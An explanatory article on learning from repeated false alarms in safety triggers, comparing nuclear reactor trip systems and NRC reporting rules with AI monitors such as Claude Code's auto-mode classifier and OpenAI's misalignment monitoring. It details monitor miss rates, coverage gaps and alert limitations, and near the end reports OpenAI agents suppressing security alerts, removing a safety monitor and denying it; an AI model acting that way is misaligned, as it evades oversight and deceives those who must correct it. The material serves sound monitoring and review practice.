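# Learning from repeated false alarms in automated safety trigger systems

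## What a safety trigger does and what counts as a false alarm

A safety trigger is a device or program that automatically acts or raises an alert when a measured value or score crosses a limit. Nuclear reactors have triggers that shut them down when power or pressure rises too high. Aircraft, railways, ships and hospital wards also have safety triggers. More recently, companies that run AI systems have added AI monitors. An AI monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or stops suspicious ones.

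Every safety trigger sometimes fires when nothing is wrong. The people in charge can reset it and carry on if this happens once, but if it keeps happening, they have to choose whether to tolerate it, recalibrate the trigger (change its threshold, filter or logic while keeping it in service), bypass it (switch it off for a time) or retire it for good. To choose well, they need to know why the trigger fired and how it performs when the danger is real. People tend to confuse the two when they talk about "false alarms".

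### From sensor to action

A trigger has a sensor or classifier that produces a reading, a threshold at which it fires (engineers call this a setpoint), logic that combines the readings, and an action. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Standard Review Plan*, a reactor trip system includes all the equipment from the sensors to the devices that carry out the action, including signal conditioners, logic, bypasses and interlocks. A fault in any of these parts can set off the trigger or keep it from firing.

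A reactor trip drives the control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction. One of the simpler trips responds to high neutron flux, a measure of reactor power. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the reactor trips when two of four measuring channels exceed 109% of rated power, according to *RPS/SSPS*, an anonymous set of study notes on the plant's safety documents.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a trigger with much the same parts. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by issuing commands, or "tool calls", to other software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier checks each tool call before it runs for destructive actions such as mass deletion of files. The text of the call replaces the sensor reading, and a list of rules replaces the setpoint. The blog gu-log (2026) counted more than twenty default rules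 for blocking, with exceptions for routine work such as installing packages that a project has already declared. The trigger's action is to block the call, after which the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

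### Spurious and unneeded activations

An activation is any firing of a trigger, for whatever reason. A demand is an occasion when the hazard is really present and the trigger should fire. NUREG-1022, the NRC's guidance on reporting events, describes a clear example. A forest fire burned close to the power lines of a plant running at full power, the plant lost both sources of outside electricity, and both emergency diesel generators received a start signal and took up their loads as designed. A miss is a demand on which the trigger does not fire, and this would have been one if the start signal had not come.

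A false alarm is any activation that the hazard did not warrant. It is a spurious activation if the trigger activated without the condition it monitors, for example because a sensor failed. It is an unneeded activation if the condition was real but there was no danger.

On 3 October 2015, the reactor at the Waterford nuclear plant in Louisiana was at full power when it tripped automatically at 23:07 and all the control rods went in. The plant notified the regulator less than four hours later, and its entry in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 5, 2015* (2015) lists the cause as still under investigation. Lochbaum (2016) later explained the cause in *Command and Control*, a post on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. A resistor on a circuit card had failed and produced an indication of a cooling problem that did not exist, which made the trip a spurious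 activation. Spurious activations can also happen without an equipment failure. Lochbaum writes that five days before the Waterford trip, the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey tripped because workers testing its protection system had accidentally introduced a false signal of high pressure.

After the Waterford trip, the emergency feedwater system also started. This backup supplies water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The plant's notice to the NRC lists a "valid" actuation alongside the trip and describes the emergency feedwater as starting "as expected". The backup responded properly to the plant's condition, but it wasn't needed to maintain the water level in the steam generators because the main feedwater system was still supplying both of them.

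### A valid signal can start a needless action

The NRC calls a signal valid if it arises from actual plant conditions that meet the requirements for starting the system, whether or not the plant needed the system. In one of the agency's examples, operators at a boiling water reactor had already inserted all the control rods when the water level in the vessel fell and set off a reactor trip. A trip only inserts the rods, so the plant did not need this one, but the NRC treats the signal as valid because a sensor had measured a real physical quantity that was at its setpoint.

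The NRC's *November 20, 2013 ROP Public Meeting Handout* (2013) follows the same reasoning. In it, the staff tentatively agreed with industry commenters that the validity of an actuation does not depend on the state of the plant, including whether it was in a mode that might need the system. The staff offered the handout for discussion and stated that it was not an agency position, but it is consistent with the published guidance.

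Human error does not determine whether a trigger's activation was valid or needed. In another of the NRC's examples, a technician caused a short circuit during a calibration, which cut power to an essential electrical bus and led a diesel generator to start. The start was valid because the bus had lost power, and it was arguably needed too.

The two kinds of false alarm call for different repairs. After a spurious activation, investigators should look for a broken part, a bad connection or a careless test. An unneeded activation can happen when every part is working properly, so replacing the sensor won't help, and any fault lies in the threshold or the logic. Official documents draw this distinction less clearly. NRC guidance on digital safety systems uses "spurious operation" for a safety function that starts without a valid demand, while the NRC's *Issue 8*, a study of needless emergency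 cooling, uses "spurious", "inadvertent" and "unneeded" without clearly distinguishing them. Anyone comparing records from different plants or decades has to check what the terms covered.

With AI monitors, whether a false alarm is unneeded or spurious depends on how the designers wrote the condition. Suppose a rule blocks mass deletion, and an agent tries to delete a folder of temporary files that the user asked it to clear. The block is an unneeded activation because the deletion is real but harmless. If the classifier had mistaken a harmless listing command for a deletion, the block would be spurious. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), however, tests language models as monitors that must judge whether a piece of work shows "misbehavior" of any form. Misbehavior is then both the condition and the hazard, so every false alarm is spurious by definition and leaves less evidence of what went wrong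 than a false alarm from a concrete rule.

### Why rare hazards produce mostly false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* measures a monitor's miss rate, the share of real misbehaviour that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate, the share of benign cases that it flags. Recall, the share of demands on which a trigger fires, is one minus the miss rate. Precision, the share of activations that were real demands, matters most to the person answering the alarm, but none of these figures measures it.

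A hypothetical monitor checks one million agent sessions, of which 100 are dangerous. It correctly flags 95% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones, which would make it a very good monitor.

- Of the 100 dangerous sessions it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 999,900 safe sessions it flags 0.1%, or about 1,000.
- It therefore raises about 1,095 flags, and 95 / 1,095 is about 9%.

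More than nine flags in ten are false. In general, if p is the share of occasions that are dangerous (the base rate), r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When p is small, precision depends mainly on the size of f relative to p. Here f is one in a thousand and p is one in ten thousand, so false flags outnumber true ones by about ten to one. Better recall would barely help, because even a monitor that caught all 100 dangerous sessions would have a precision of only 9.1%. To make half the flags true, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one safe session in 10,500.

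The table shows the same monitor, unchanged, over a million sessions with different numbers of dangerous ones.

| Dangerous sessions per million | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The top row resembles a laboratory test, where researchers often include as many bad cases as good ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that benchmarks fix the share of misuse far above any rate found in deployment, so published scores that depend on precision reveal little about how a monitor will perform in use. A buyer who saw 99.9% precision in testing and 9% in service might conclude that the monitor had broken, even though it had not changed.

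A monitor is still useful when only 9% of its flags are correct. A flag raises the chance that a session is dangerous from one in 10,000 to about one in twelve, and a pass lowers it to about one in 200,000. A team that reviews the flagged sessions reads 1,095 instead of a million and finds 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. The team may not have the capacity to read 1,095 sessions, though, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* argues that review capacity sets the threshold. In one earlier set-up that the paper describes, human reviewers could check 2% of the agent's runs. For a million sessions, that would be 20,000 reviews, and at least 99.5% of them would find nothing because only 100 sessions are dangerous.

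### Trading misses against false alarms

A lower threshold catches more demands but produces more false alarms, so designers can rarely minimize both missed demands and false alarms. The NRC's reporting rules rest on the premise that safety systems should work when called upon and should not be challenged frequently or unnecessarily. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, also warns in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* that poorly calibrated monitoring of AI agents may overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

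Claude Code's monitor, a two-stage classifier, shows the tradeoff between false alarms and misses. According to gu-log's report on Anthropic's evaluation, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 tool calls sampled from real traffic, while the full pipeline wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the full pipeline also missed more in both test sets: 17% instead of 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% instead of 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. The 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

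Whether this was a good bargain depends on the base rate and on what each error costs. Per occasion, the expected cost of a trigger's errors is

p(1 − r) × cost of a miss + (1 − p)f × cost of a false alarm

If one tool call in 10,000 were dangerous (again an invented figure), the second stage would spare users about 7,800 false blocks for each extra dangerous call it missed. The second stage is worth using if a miss does less harm than 7,800 interruptions. That is probably true for an agent editing a hobby project, but it may well not be for an agent with access to a company's only copy of its customer records.

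Sometimes no threshold gives the balance the designers want. Many AI monitors score cases on a short scale, and some benign cases get the top score. If 1% of benign cases get the top score, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* shows, then every threshold that flags anything has a false-alarm rate of at least 1%. A lower rate requires a different classifier or different logic.

A miss allows an accident to proceed. The morning after the Waterford trip, at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, a stuck-open relief valve let more than 80 gallons of reactor coolant a minute run into a drain tank. Pressure in the tank pushed down the float of its level gauge. When the operators checked the gauge, it read minus 9%, below empty, although the tank had been at 52% before the leak began. Lochbaum reports that they took about three hours to recognise the leak, and that the reactor lost an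 estimated 16,570 gallons. An automatic trigger connected to that gauge would have missed the leak too. A faulty instrument can cause either a miss or a false alarm, and at Waterford it caused a false alarm, which is the safer error. Designers of reactor protection systems aim for instrument failures to have this effect, and as a result, Lochbaum notes, failed instruments have caused several automatic shutdowns.

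False alarms interrupt output and wear out equipment. Waterford went from full power to none. Safety injection, which pumps cold borated water into a reactor that is losing coolant, puts thermal stress on the injection nozzles, and the plant must then remove the boron before it can restart. The NRC considered the nozzle wear an economic problem. Its safety concern was that operators who had stopped many needless injections might one day stop a needed one (discussed in a later section).

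A false alarm can also start a hazardous sequence. A sudden shutdown makes other systems change state quickly, and any of them may be faulty. In July 2017, Waterford's main electrical buses lost outside power after a manual trip of the main generator. The plant's electrical supply should have switched to another set of transformers, but the NRC found that an inadequate design change had prevented the transfer. Nobody has called that trip a false alarm, but an automatic trip on a bad signal could have triggered the same failure when no shutdown was needed.

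For an AI agent, a false block usually does less harm. But enough false blocks in one session bring back the manual approvals that the monitor was meant to replace. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who must approve everything stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### What the number of false alarms leaves open

The number of false alarms doesn't show how good a monitor is unless it is divided by the number of safe occasions. A thousand false alarms could come from the excellent monitor in the worked example, or from a bad one that flagged a tenth of only ten thousand safe sessions. Even the resulting rate doesn't measure misses, since a trigger with a cut wire never gives a false alarm but misses every real danger.

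Misses are also much harder to count, because they appear only when a demand comes, and demands are rare. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) describes a plant with two emergency diesel generators, each with a load sequencer that connects equipment to it in order. Both sequencers had passed their tests, one less than six weeks before the plant needed the generators. Both generators then failed, for different reasons, and neither failure could have been predicted from a record of false alarms.

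A raw count of activations also cannot prove that a trigger is useful. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer story, reports that about 10% of one team's sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". That may be true, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls, and its errors are independent, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Distinguishing useful blocks from false alarms requires a record of what each block stopped.

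## Recording every activation

Months after a trigger fires, someone may have to work out why it fired and whether it should have. That person probably wasn't there, and an alarm log with only the time and the trigger's name won't help them much. A more useful record has eight fields.

| Field | What a reviewer can use it for |
|---|---|
| Time, and what else was going on | Matching the activation to a test, repair, storm or software release |
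| Input values before and after the trigger fired | Checking whether the watched condition was real |
| Threshold and software version in force | Comparing the activation with others under the same settings |
| Action the trigger took | Estimating what a false alarm cost, and checking that the equipment worked |
| Who reset it, when and on what grounds | Finding out whether anyone looked for a cause before carrying on |
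| Provisional verdict | Seeing what the staff believed when they restarted |
| Final verdict, with its date and evidence | Counting false alarms and calculating precision |
| Link to the repair | Checking that the repair dealt with the cause |

The input values should come from every channel, including any that disagreed with the ones that set off the trigger. If one channel jumped while three stayed level, the fault is more likely in that channel than in the plant. Operators can also replay stored readings, running a proposed setting over past data to see when the trigger would have fired. This requires a continuous record, because a file of activations can show which ones a higher threshold would have avoided but not which extra ones a lower threshold would have caused.

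The threshold and version matter because changing either can make a trigger fire less often without making it more reliable. If a trigger fired six times last year and twice this year, someone may have raised the threshold or, with an AI monitor, the supplier may have changed the model without telling anyone.

A record needs two verdicts because staff often have to decide whether to restart before anyone has found the cause. At Waterford, the failed resistor was found only after the plant had notified the regulator. Official classifications change too. On 18 October 2021, the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota reported a condition that could have kept a safety system from doing its job, then withdrew the report eight weeks later. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 17, 2021* (2021) keeps the original notice and prints the retraction below it. Operators should likewise keep their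 provisional verdicts when they revise them, because otherwise they can't tell how often their quick judgements were wrong.

Each activation needs its own record, even when several belong to one event. For example, a single verdict for the whole night at Waterford would have been wrong about either the spurious trip or the unneeded emergency feedwater start.

The circumstances of an activation can matter more than anything the trigger measured. In October 2023, a crew drilling horizontally under the Prairie Island site damaged control cables, and one of the two reactors tripped. The reactor's instrument readings could not have shown that drilling was the cause. Xcel Energy's *Licensee Event Report* (2024), from the plant's operator, attributes the event to a weak approval process for excavation permits and poor oversight of the crew. NRC inspectors also criticised the oversight. The company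 replaced the cable and changed several procedures.

### What US nuclear plants must report

The NRC rewrote its reporting rules in 1983, partly because of the accident at Three Mile Island. One of them, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a plant to send a written Licensee Event Report within 60 days of discovering certain events. The current text, in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, covers any manual or automatic actuation of listed systems, including the reactor protection system, emergency core cooling, auxiliary feedwater and the emergency diesel generators. It applies at any power level, however minor the part that started the event.

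A companion rule, 10 CFR 50.72, requires faster notice by telephone. The deadline and form of a plant's report depend largely on whether the actuation was valid. NUREG-1022, the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, counts an actuation as valid if real plant conditions set it off or someone started the system on purpose, and as invalid otherwise.

| Actuation | Fast telephone notice | Report within 60 days |
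|---|---|---|
| Unplanned trip of a critical reactor (one with a self-sustaining chain reaction), valid or invalid | Within 4 hours | Written |
| Valid actuation of most other listed systems | Within 8 hours, or 4 if emergency coolant entered the reactor system or should have | Written |
| Invalid actuation of another listed system | None | Written or by telephone |
| Invalid actuation of a system that was properly out of service or had already done its job | None | None |
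| Actuation that was part of a planned sequence | None | None |

The exemption for planned actuations is narrow. In one of the NRC's examples, maintenance workers at a boiling water reactor fitted a jumper, a temporary electrical connection, to prevent unwanted actuations. They knew it might lose contact, wrote the risk into the work request and briefed the operators. When it did lose contact, several valves closed and a gas treatment system started. The actuations were invalid, so the plant did not have to notify the NRC promptly by telephone. But it still had to report them within 60 days, because the workers had known only that the actuations might happen.

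### What the telephone option saves and loses

A written report must describe the plant's condition before the event, the times at which things happened, the cause of each failure if known, and the maker and model of each failed component. It must also assess the safety consequences, set out the corrective actions and refer to any similar events at the same plant that the operator knows of. These items cover many of the fields in the table above. The rule doesn't list the setpoint or software version in force, though, so a plant could comply and still lack what it needs for a replay.

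The telephone report is much shorter. The caller should say which systems and trains actuated (a train is one of the duplicate sets of equipment in a safety system), whether each actuation was complete or partial, and whether the system started and worked. The NRC does not count the telephone report as a Licensee Event Report.

This information covers only the equipment that the signal started, not why the signal occurred. That makes some sense for a regulator worried about misses, because an invalid start is an unplanned test of a pump or generator, and the telephone report gives the result. The option does not extend to trips of a critical reactor, because a sudden shutdown disturbs the whole plant even if the signal was false.

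The option saves a lot of work. If a pump started on a bad signal, ran normally and stopped, a long narrative and safety assessment would mostly confirm that nothing had happened. But if an invalid actuation reveals a defect that would keep the system from working, the plant must still report it under other parts of the rules.

A telephone report can omit the information engineers need to prevent the next false alarm. Without it, another plant with the same model of relay won't learn that the relay fails, and readers won't learn whether the same thing happened last year. The NRC's October 2021 notices include a telephone report of an invalid containment isolation, after which relief valves cycled. Plants should record the cause of an activation with physical effects like that, even if the law doesn't require it.

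The telephone option also biases the public record. Anyone who counts only written reports will miss spurious starts that plants reported by telephone, but will still find starts that were valid and unneeded. The bias will probably continue because the parallel rule for plants licensed under Part 53 of the same code (also on eCFR) keeps the option.

On balance, the lighter rule is reasonable as long as the plant investigates the cause and keeps its own record of the result. A written report is worth the extra work when a part has failed before or other plants use the same part.

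### A valid start without an accident

Plants also promptly report valid actuations when no accident is under way. On 3 October 2021, Prairie Island's second reactor was shut down for refuelling when preparations for a test produced a start signal for an auxiliary feedwater pump. The plant notified the NRC about six hours later, and the agency's *Event Notification Report for October 03, 2021* (2021) lists the actuation as valid. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 19, 2023* (2023) has a similar case from another plant, where "an incorrect action" started a feedwater pump during a cold shutdown.

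An older case at Prairie Island shows why the word "valid" can't replace the input values. The plant has a motor-driven cooling water pump, No. 121, that is used both in routine operation and for long-term cooling after an accident. According to a system description in the NRC's files, the pump starts on a safety injection signal, which can mean that a reactor is losing coolant. It also starts if pressure in its discharge header, the pipe that collects the pumps' output, falls below 80 pounds per square inch. Workers can cause such a drop by switching from one pump to another.

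In March 1994 the plant reported that No. 121 had started by itself in this way. In its report, also in the NRC's files, the plant described the start as a response to an ordinary process change and did not class it as an actuation of a safety feature. Under the present definition, both this start and one during a loss of coolant would be called "valid", so a reviewer who has only that word can't tell a routine pump swap from an accident. The header pressure and the name of the signal would show which one had occurred.

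The same report shows why the record should link to the repair. No. 121 had started unexpectedly before, and the plant had responded by revising its procedures for routine tests and annual maintenance, but not the procedure for operating the system. After the later maintenance job, workers used that operating procedure to test another pump, No. 12, and it didn't mention that a swap could start No. 121. An entry that said only "procedures revised" would have hidden this gap, whereas a link to the exact documents would have let the next planner check whether the procedure they planned to use had been revised.

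### Activations that no rule covers

Reporting rules leave out many activations. Under NUREG-1022, a trigger with several channels counts as actuated only when enough of them trip to complete its logic. At Salem, the high-power trip needs two channels of four, so a fault that trips one channel leaves the reactor running and normally does not have to be reported. But a false reading on one more channel would then shut the reactor down. Plants should record single-channel trips in the same form as full activations, because they may be the only warning that a channel is failing.

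Other industries may have wider gaps in reporting. In July 2026, Barclay Chemicals in Dublin apologised for a false critical incident alarm. Its site is in the top tier under the EU's Seveso rules for facilities that hold large quantities of hazardous substances. The Irish Times' *Chemical company apologises for false critical incident alarm* (2026) describes how residents spent an anxious night fearing a toxic release and afterwards asked for better communication. If a law requires a report only when a substance escapes or somebody is hurt, an alarm like this need not be reported, even if it frightens many people, and the company's own record may be the only one. The US nuclear rule bases the duty to report on the actuation itself, which is better for learning from false alarms.

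### What an AI monitor's alert contains

OpenAI runs a monitor that can send alerts to developers who build agents on its models. *Misalignment monitoring*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, explains that the monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when the consequences could be serious, such as when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can stop the conversation.

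To send an alert, OpenAI first sends the developer's server a short message with an identification number and a time. The developer's software then uses the number to fetch the alert, which contains an error category, a reason, the identifiers of the request and response concerned, and a field called "request_paused".

OpenAI says the reason may be empty, for example for requests under Zero Data Retention, its arrangement for customers who don't want it to keep their data. When there is a reason, it describes only a category of concern, without a transcript or investigation results. Customers with the strictest privacy terms may therefore get the least explanation, and they have to store the most themselves.

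OpenAI also warns that a flag is a reason to review the agent's actions, not proof that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against its instructions. It acknowledges that the monitor can flag legitimate work and miss real problems. The provisional verdict on a new flag should therefore be "undecided" until a person compares what the agent did with what the user asked for.

If the "request_paused" field is true, OpenAI's system has registered a block, but the agent may not have stopped, and the block does not undo the agent's earlier actions. A deletion could have finished before the monitor flagged a problem. A developer therefore has to check the agent's log of tool calls to fill in the action field.

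A lack of alerts may also mean little, because the monitor covers requests made through OpenAI's Responses programming interface but not those made through Chat Completions. Even with Responses, it can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer uses certain methods of carrying context from one request to the next. To calculate a false-alarm rate, a developer has to know which sessions the monitor covered, because only those belong in the denominator.

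OpenAI states that its alerts "do not provide a complete audit history", and looking up an old alert may return an error because the record is missing, inaccessible or incomplete. The developer should therefore copy each alert when it arrives, along with any error that a stopped request returns. OpenAI recommends keeping the request and response identifiers, the tool calls and the application's own records. For a later review, the developer also needs the user's instruction, the versions of the agent's model and prompt, and the state of any affected files before and after.

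One field in the record will stay partly blank because the documented alert format has no place for a score, threshold or monitor version. If flags double in a week when the developer changed nothing, the developer may suspect that OpenAI has updated the monitor but can't confirm it from the alerts.

The agent should not be able to alter these records or the alerts that feed them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had suppressed automatic security alerts and that another had removed a safety monitor, then wrongly denied doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

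### Two sample records

Both records are invented. The reactor trip uses Salem's setpoint, and the AI flag follows OpenAI's alert format. In the reactor case, technicians had already put one channel in its tripped state for a calibration, so a single false reading was enough to shut down the reactor. In the AI case, the provisional verdict turned out to be wrong.

| Field | Reactor trip | AI flag |
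|---|---|---|
| Time and circumstances | 14 March 2026, 10:42:17, at full power. Technicians were calibrating channel 1 and had put it in its tripped state. | 25 August 2026. Last deletion at 11:59:12, alert at 12:00:00. The agent was clearing out a test database. |
| Input before | Channels 2, 3 and 4 all read 100% of rated power. | The user's instruction was to delete the old test tables. The database held 14 tables. |
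| Input when the trigger fired, and after | Channel 2 read 121% for 0.2 seconds, then 100%. Channels 3 and 4 read 100% until the rods went in. | The agent sent 14 delete commands (log attached, with request and response identifiers). The alert's reason was empty. No tables remained. |
| Threshold and version | 109% on two of four channels; setpoint sheet, revision 7. | Monitor: not supplied. Agent: model and prompt versions of 20 August. |
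| Action taken | All control rods went in. Auxiliary feedwater started on low water level (separate record). | "request_paused" was true, but all 14 deletions had already finished. |
| Reset | Shift manager, 16:30, after technicians had taken channel 2 out of service and restored channel 1. | On-call engineer, 13:10. The task resumed in a new conversation with read-only access. |
| Provisional verdict | 14 March: spurious, because only channel 2 read high. | 25 August: unneeded, because the user had asked for deletions. |
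| Final verdict | 2 April: spurious. Engineers found a loose connector in channel 2's cable. | 27 August: a real demand. Two of the tables held customer records, which the instruction did not cover. |
| Link to the repair | Work order 311: new connector on channel 2, and inspection of the same connector on the other three channels. | Ticket 882: both tables restored from backup. The agent's account can now delete only test tables. |
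| Report to the regulator | Telephone notice at 12:55; written report on 6 May. | None required. |

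## Reviewing one activation

In the AI half of the sample records, the first verdict was wrong and stood for two days. A review exists to catch such mistakes. Its steps need a fixed order, because resetting a trigger or restarting a process can destroy evidence. A workable order is:

1. Make the situation safe. Check that the trigger's action finished, and complete by hand anything it left undone.
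2. Preserve the data before anyone resets, repairs or reruns anything.
3. Presume that the alarm is true.
4. Check it against measurements that do not depend on the trigger's own sensor or classifier.
5. Assign a verdict: true, spurious, unneeded or undetermined.
6. Find the cause.
7. Test the cause by looking for evidence that would prove it wrong.
8. Decide whether to restart, and on what conditions.

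The first two steps can conflict. Technicians who quickly replace a suspect circuit card make the plant safer but may lose the only proof that the card had failed, so they should label and keep the old card. Pausing an AI agent's process and withdrawing the agent's access usually preserves more evidence than deleting its workspace.

### Presuming the alarm true

Reviewers do well to presume that an alarm is true until they have checked it, even though most alarms about rare hazards are false. Acting on a false alarm may waste an hour, while dismissing a true one may lead to the loss of a reactor or a customer database. The presumption also affects what reviewers look for. Someone who expects a false alarm can nearly always find a plausible reason for one, such as a technician working nearby or a user who had asked for some deletions.

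The check needs a measurement that the suspected fault could not have affected. Comparing the trigger's own channels, as in the sample reactor trip, is only convincing if each channel has its own sensor, cable and power supply. Measuring a different physical quantity is better still. For example, a sustained surge in reactor power should also raise the coolant temperature.

For an AI agent, the independent evidence includes the database's own log, the state of the files and the user's instruction. A second language model that reads the same transcript gives a second opinion, but it can't detect actions missing from the transcript.

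### Four verdicts

A reviewer needs a fourth verdict besides true, spurious and unneeded: undetermined, for activations where the evidence is missing or contradictory. People who want to close a case may dislike it, but without it they have to guess. They will probably guess "false" because nothing bad happened, but the absence of harm is weak evidence of a false alarm, since a working trigger also prevents harm.

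The guesses then distort the statistics. Suppose a site reviews 100 activations and finds 20 true and 50 false, with too little evidence to judge the other 30. The trigger's precision is somewhere between 20% and 50%. If staff file all 30 as false, the recorded precision will be 20%, and a manager may raise the threshold because of 30 guesses. A reviewer who records an undetermined verdict should name the missing evidence and the person who will look for it. If such verdicts become common, the site needs better records.

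Engineers can also establish that a signal was spurious before they know what caused it. For example, if readings from three working instruments contradict the signal, they can conclude it was false long before they find the loose connector that produced it.

The reviewer must send the verdict to everyone already acting on the alarm. One alert often reaches several people, and whoever closes it on one screen may assume that the others know. If a colleague has already called the police or fire service, the crews will arrive expecting real danger, and someone could get hurt even though the reviewer has correctly identified a false alarm. The reviewer should contact each responder directly and wait for an acknowledgement. Neighbours may need the message too, as they did at Barclay Chemicals.

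### Salem, February 1983

Much of the review procedure at nuclear plants in the United States comes from two failures at the Salem plant. On 22 February 1983, low water in a steam generator produced an automatic trip signal while the first of the plant's two reactors was starting up. An operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment. On 25 February, during another start-up, the protection system sent a trip signal again, but both circuit breakers that should have opened stayed closed. The operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later.

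The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* attributes the breakers' failure to a sticking undervoltage attachment, the part that should open a breaker when the automatic signal arrives. What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* lists the underlying problems as wear from improper maintenance and the lack of an adequate preventive maintenance programme.

Engineers call this kind of failure an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), meaning a foreseeable disturbance that should trigger a reactor shutdown but doesn't. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, an ATWS could rupture the reactor's cooling system or distort the valves of the emergency cooling system, either of which could lead to a core melt.

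The NRC counts the failures on both days as ATWS events. The plant was starting up again three days after the first, so the people who cleared it for restart had evidently not recognised that the automatic trip had failed. They missed it partly because the operator had acted quickly. The rods were in and the reactor was shut down, as everyone expected, so only a precise record of times could show whether the automatic or the manual signal had opened the breakers.

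Salem's failures were misses, but they are also relevant to reviewing false alarms. A reviewer who asks only whether the signal was real may never check whether the trigger's action worked. On 22 February 1983 the signal was real, and the more urgent problem was with the trigger's action. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (March 1983) lists post-trip review among the plant's management issues, separately from its equipment faults.

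### What Generic Letter 83-28 required

On 8 July 1983 the NRC wrote to every company that operated a reactor or was building one. The letter is the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), better known as Generic Letter 83-28. It covered four areas:

- Plants needed procedures and data to ensure that staff fully understood the cause of an unscheduled shutdown, and how the safety equipment had responded, before they restarted.
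- They had to identify all safety-related components correctly in their documents and keep the makers' information about them complete.
- They had to test safety-related components after maintenance.
- They had to make the reactor trip system more reliable. Pressurised water reactors with trip breakers, for example, had to make a second opening device, the shunt trip attachment, work automatically, so that an automatic trip would no longer depend on the undervoltage attachment alone.

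Operating plants had 120 days to report under oath how far they complied and when they would do the rest. A company could decline an item if it gave a safety reason. The NRC included the written review procedure among its highest priorities, but not data recording. It did expect that some plants might have to change their computers or their sequence-of-events recorders, which log the order in which signals and equipment change state. A contractor later checked one group of plants for the NRC and found the recorders' performance and output format acceptable, but it did not accept some other parts of the plants' descriptions of their data systems.

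After reading the first replies, NRC staff combined the best features into guidelines for the review itself. Before restart, a team should have:

- worked out the root cause and the sequence of events
- corrected the cause, at least for the near term
- confirmed that the major safety systems responded within their limits
- found no wider safety concern, such as a cause that recurs far more often than expected

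The leader should be a manager at shift supervisor level or above who holds, or has held, a senior operator's licence. The second member should be the shift technical advisor or an engineer with training in how reactors behave during disturbances. Both must agree to the restart, and if either refuses, the plant stays shut down until a review committee has examined the trip. The guidelines also call for comparing the trip with the plant's safety analysis and with similar past events, and for procedures that preserve the physical evidence an independent reviewer would need.

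Under Salem's version, which the NRC accepted, the senior shift supervisor files a report on every unscheduled trip, the operations manager makes the final decision, and a separate department reviews each trip independently. If nobody can positively determine the cause, the plant must investigate and take the results to its review committee.

The guidelines are more flexible than the letter's phrase "fully understood", because they send an unexplained trip to a committee rather than forbidding restart outright. That is probably wise, since an absolute ban would reward anyone who could quickly supply a plausible cause, while the committee at least has to acknowledge that the cause is unknown. This only works if staff admit that they don't know the cause, and staff at another plant thirty years later were slow to admit it.

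### The Millstone 3 pump

The third reactor at Millstone has two electric auxiliary feedwater pumps and one that runs on a steam turbine. A governor controls the turbine's speed by moving a steam valve through a mechanical linkage. If the turbine runs too fast, a separate trigger cuts off the steam. Between November 2013 and January 2014, this trigger stopped the pump three times during test starts. The activations were true because the turbine had reached the speed limit each time. The plant's owner, Dominion, had to find out why the turbine was running too fast.

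The NRC's *Millstone Power Station* (2014), a special inspection report, describes what happened. The NRC's follow-up, *Millstone Power Station Unit 3* (2015), gives the history of the bearing that caused the trouble.

| Date | Event | Dominion's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2013 | Workers fitted a new bearing in the linkage during a refuelling shutdown. | Nobody noticed that it was the wrong type. |
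| 9 August | The pump started after a reactor trip and supplied water, but its speed and pressure fluctuated. | Staff found the bearing out of position and replaced it with another of the wrong type. |
| 4 November | The pump tripped on overspeed in a quarterly test. | Staff blamed water that had condensed in the steam pipes. They closed one pipe and began weekly tests. |
| 18 December | The pump tripped when staff reopened that pipe. | They blamed water in the pipe. |
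| 23 January 2014 | The pump tripped again, despite measures to keep water out. | They corrected a joint that someone had fitted backwards, and replaced the governor and the bearing, again with the wrong type. |
| 29 January | Staff compared two old bearings and saw different makers' marks. | They identified the wrong part and fitted the correct one on 3 February. |

It was reasonable to suspect water in November, and the December trip seemed to confirm the theory because it happened just as staff reopened the suspect pipe. But an intermittent fault can coincide with unrelated events by chance. Staff could have tested the theory by checking whether water had also collected before the successful starts. In late February, Dominion's engineers found that condensate in those lines was normal for the plant and did not stop the pump from working.

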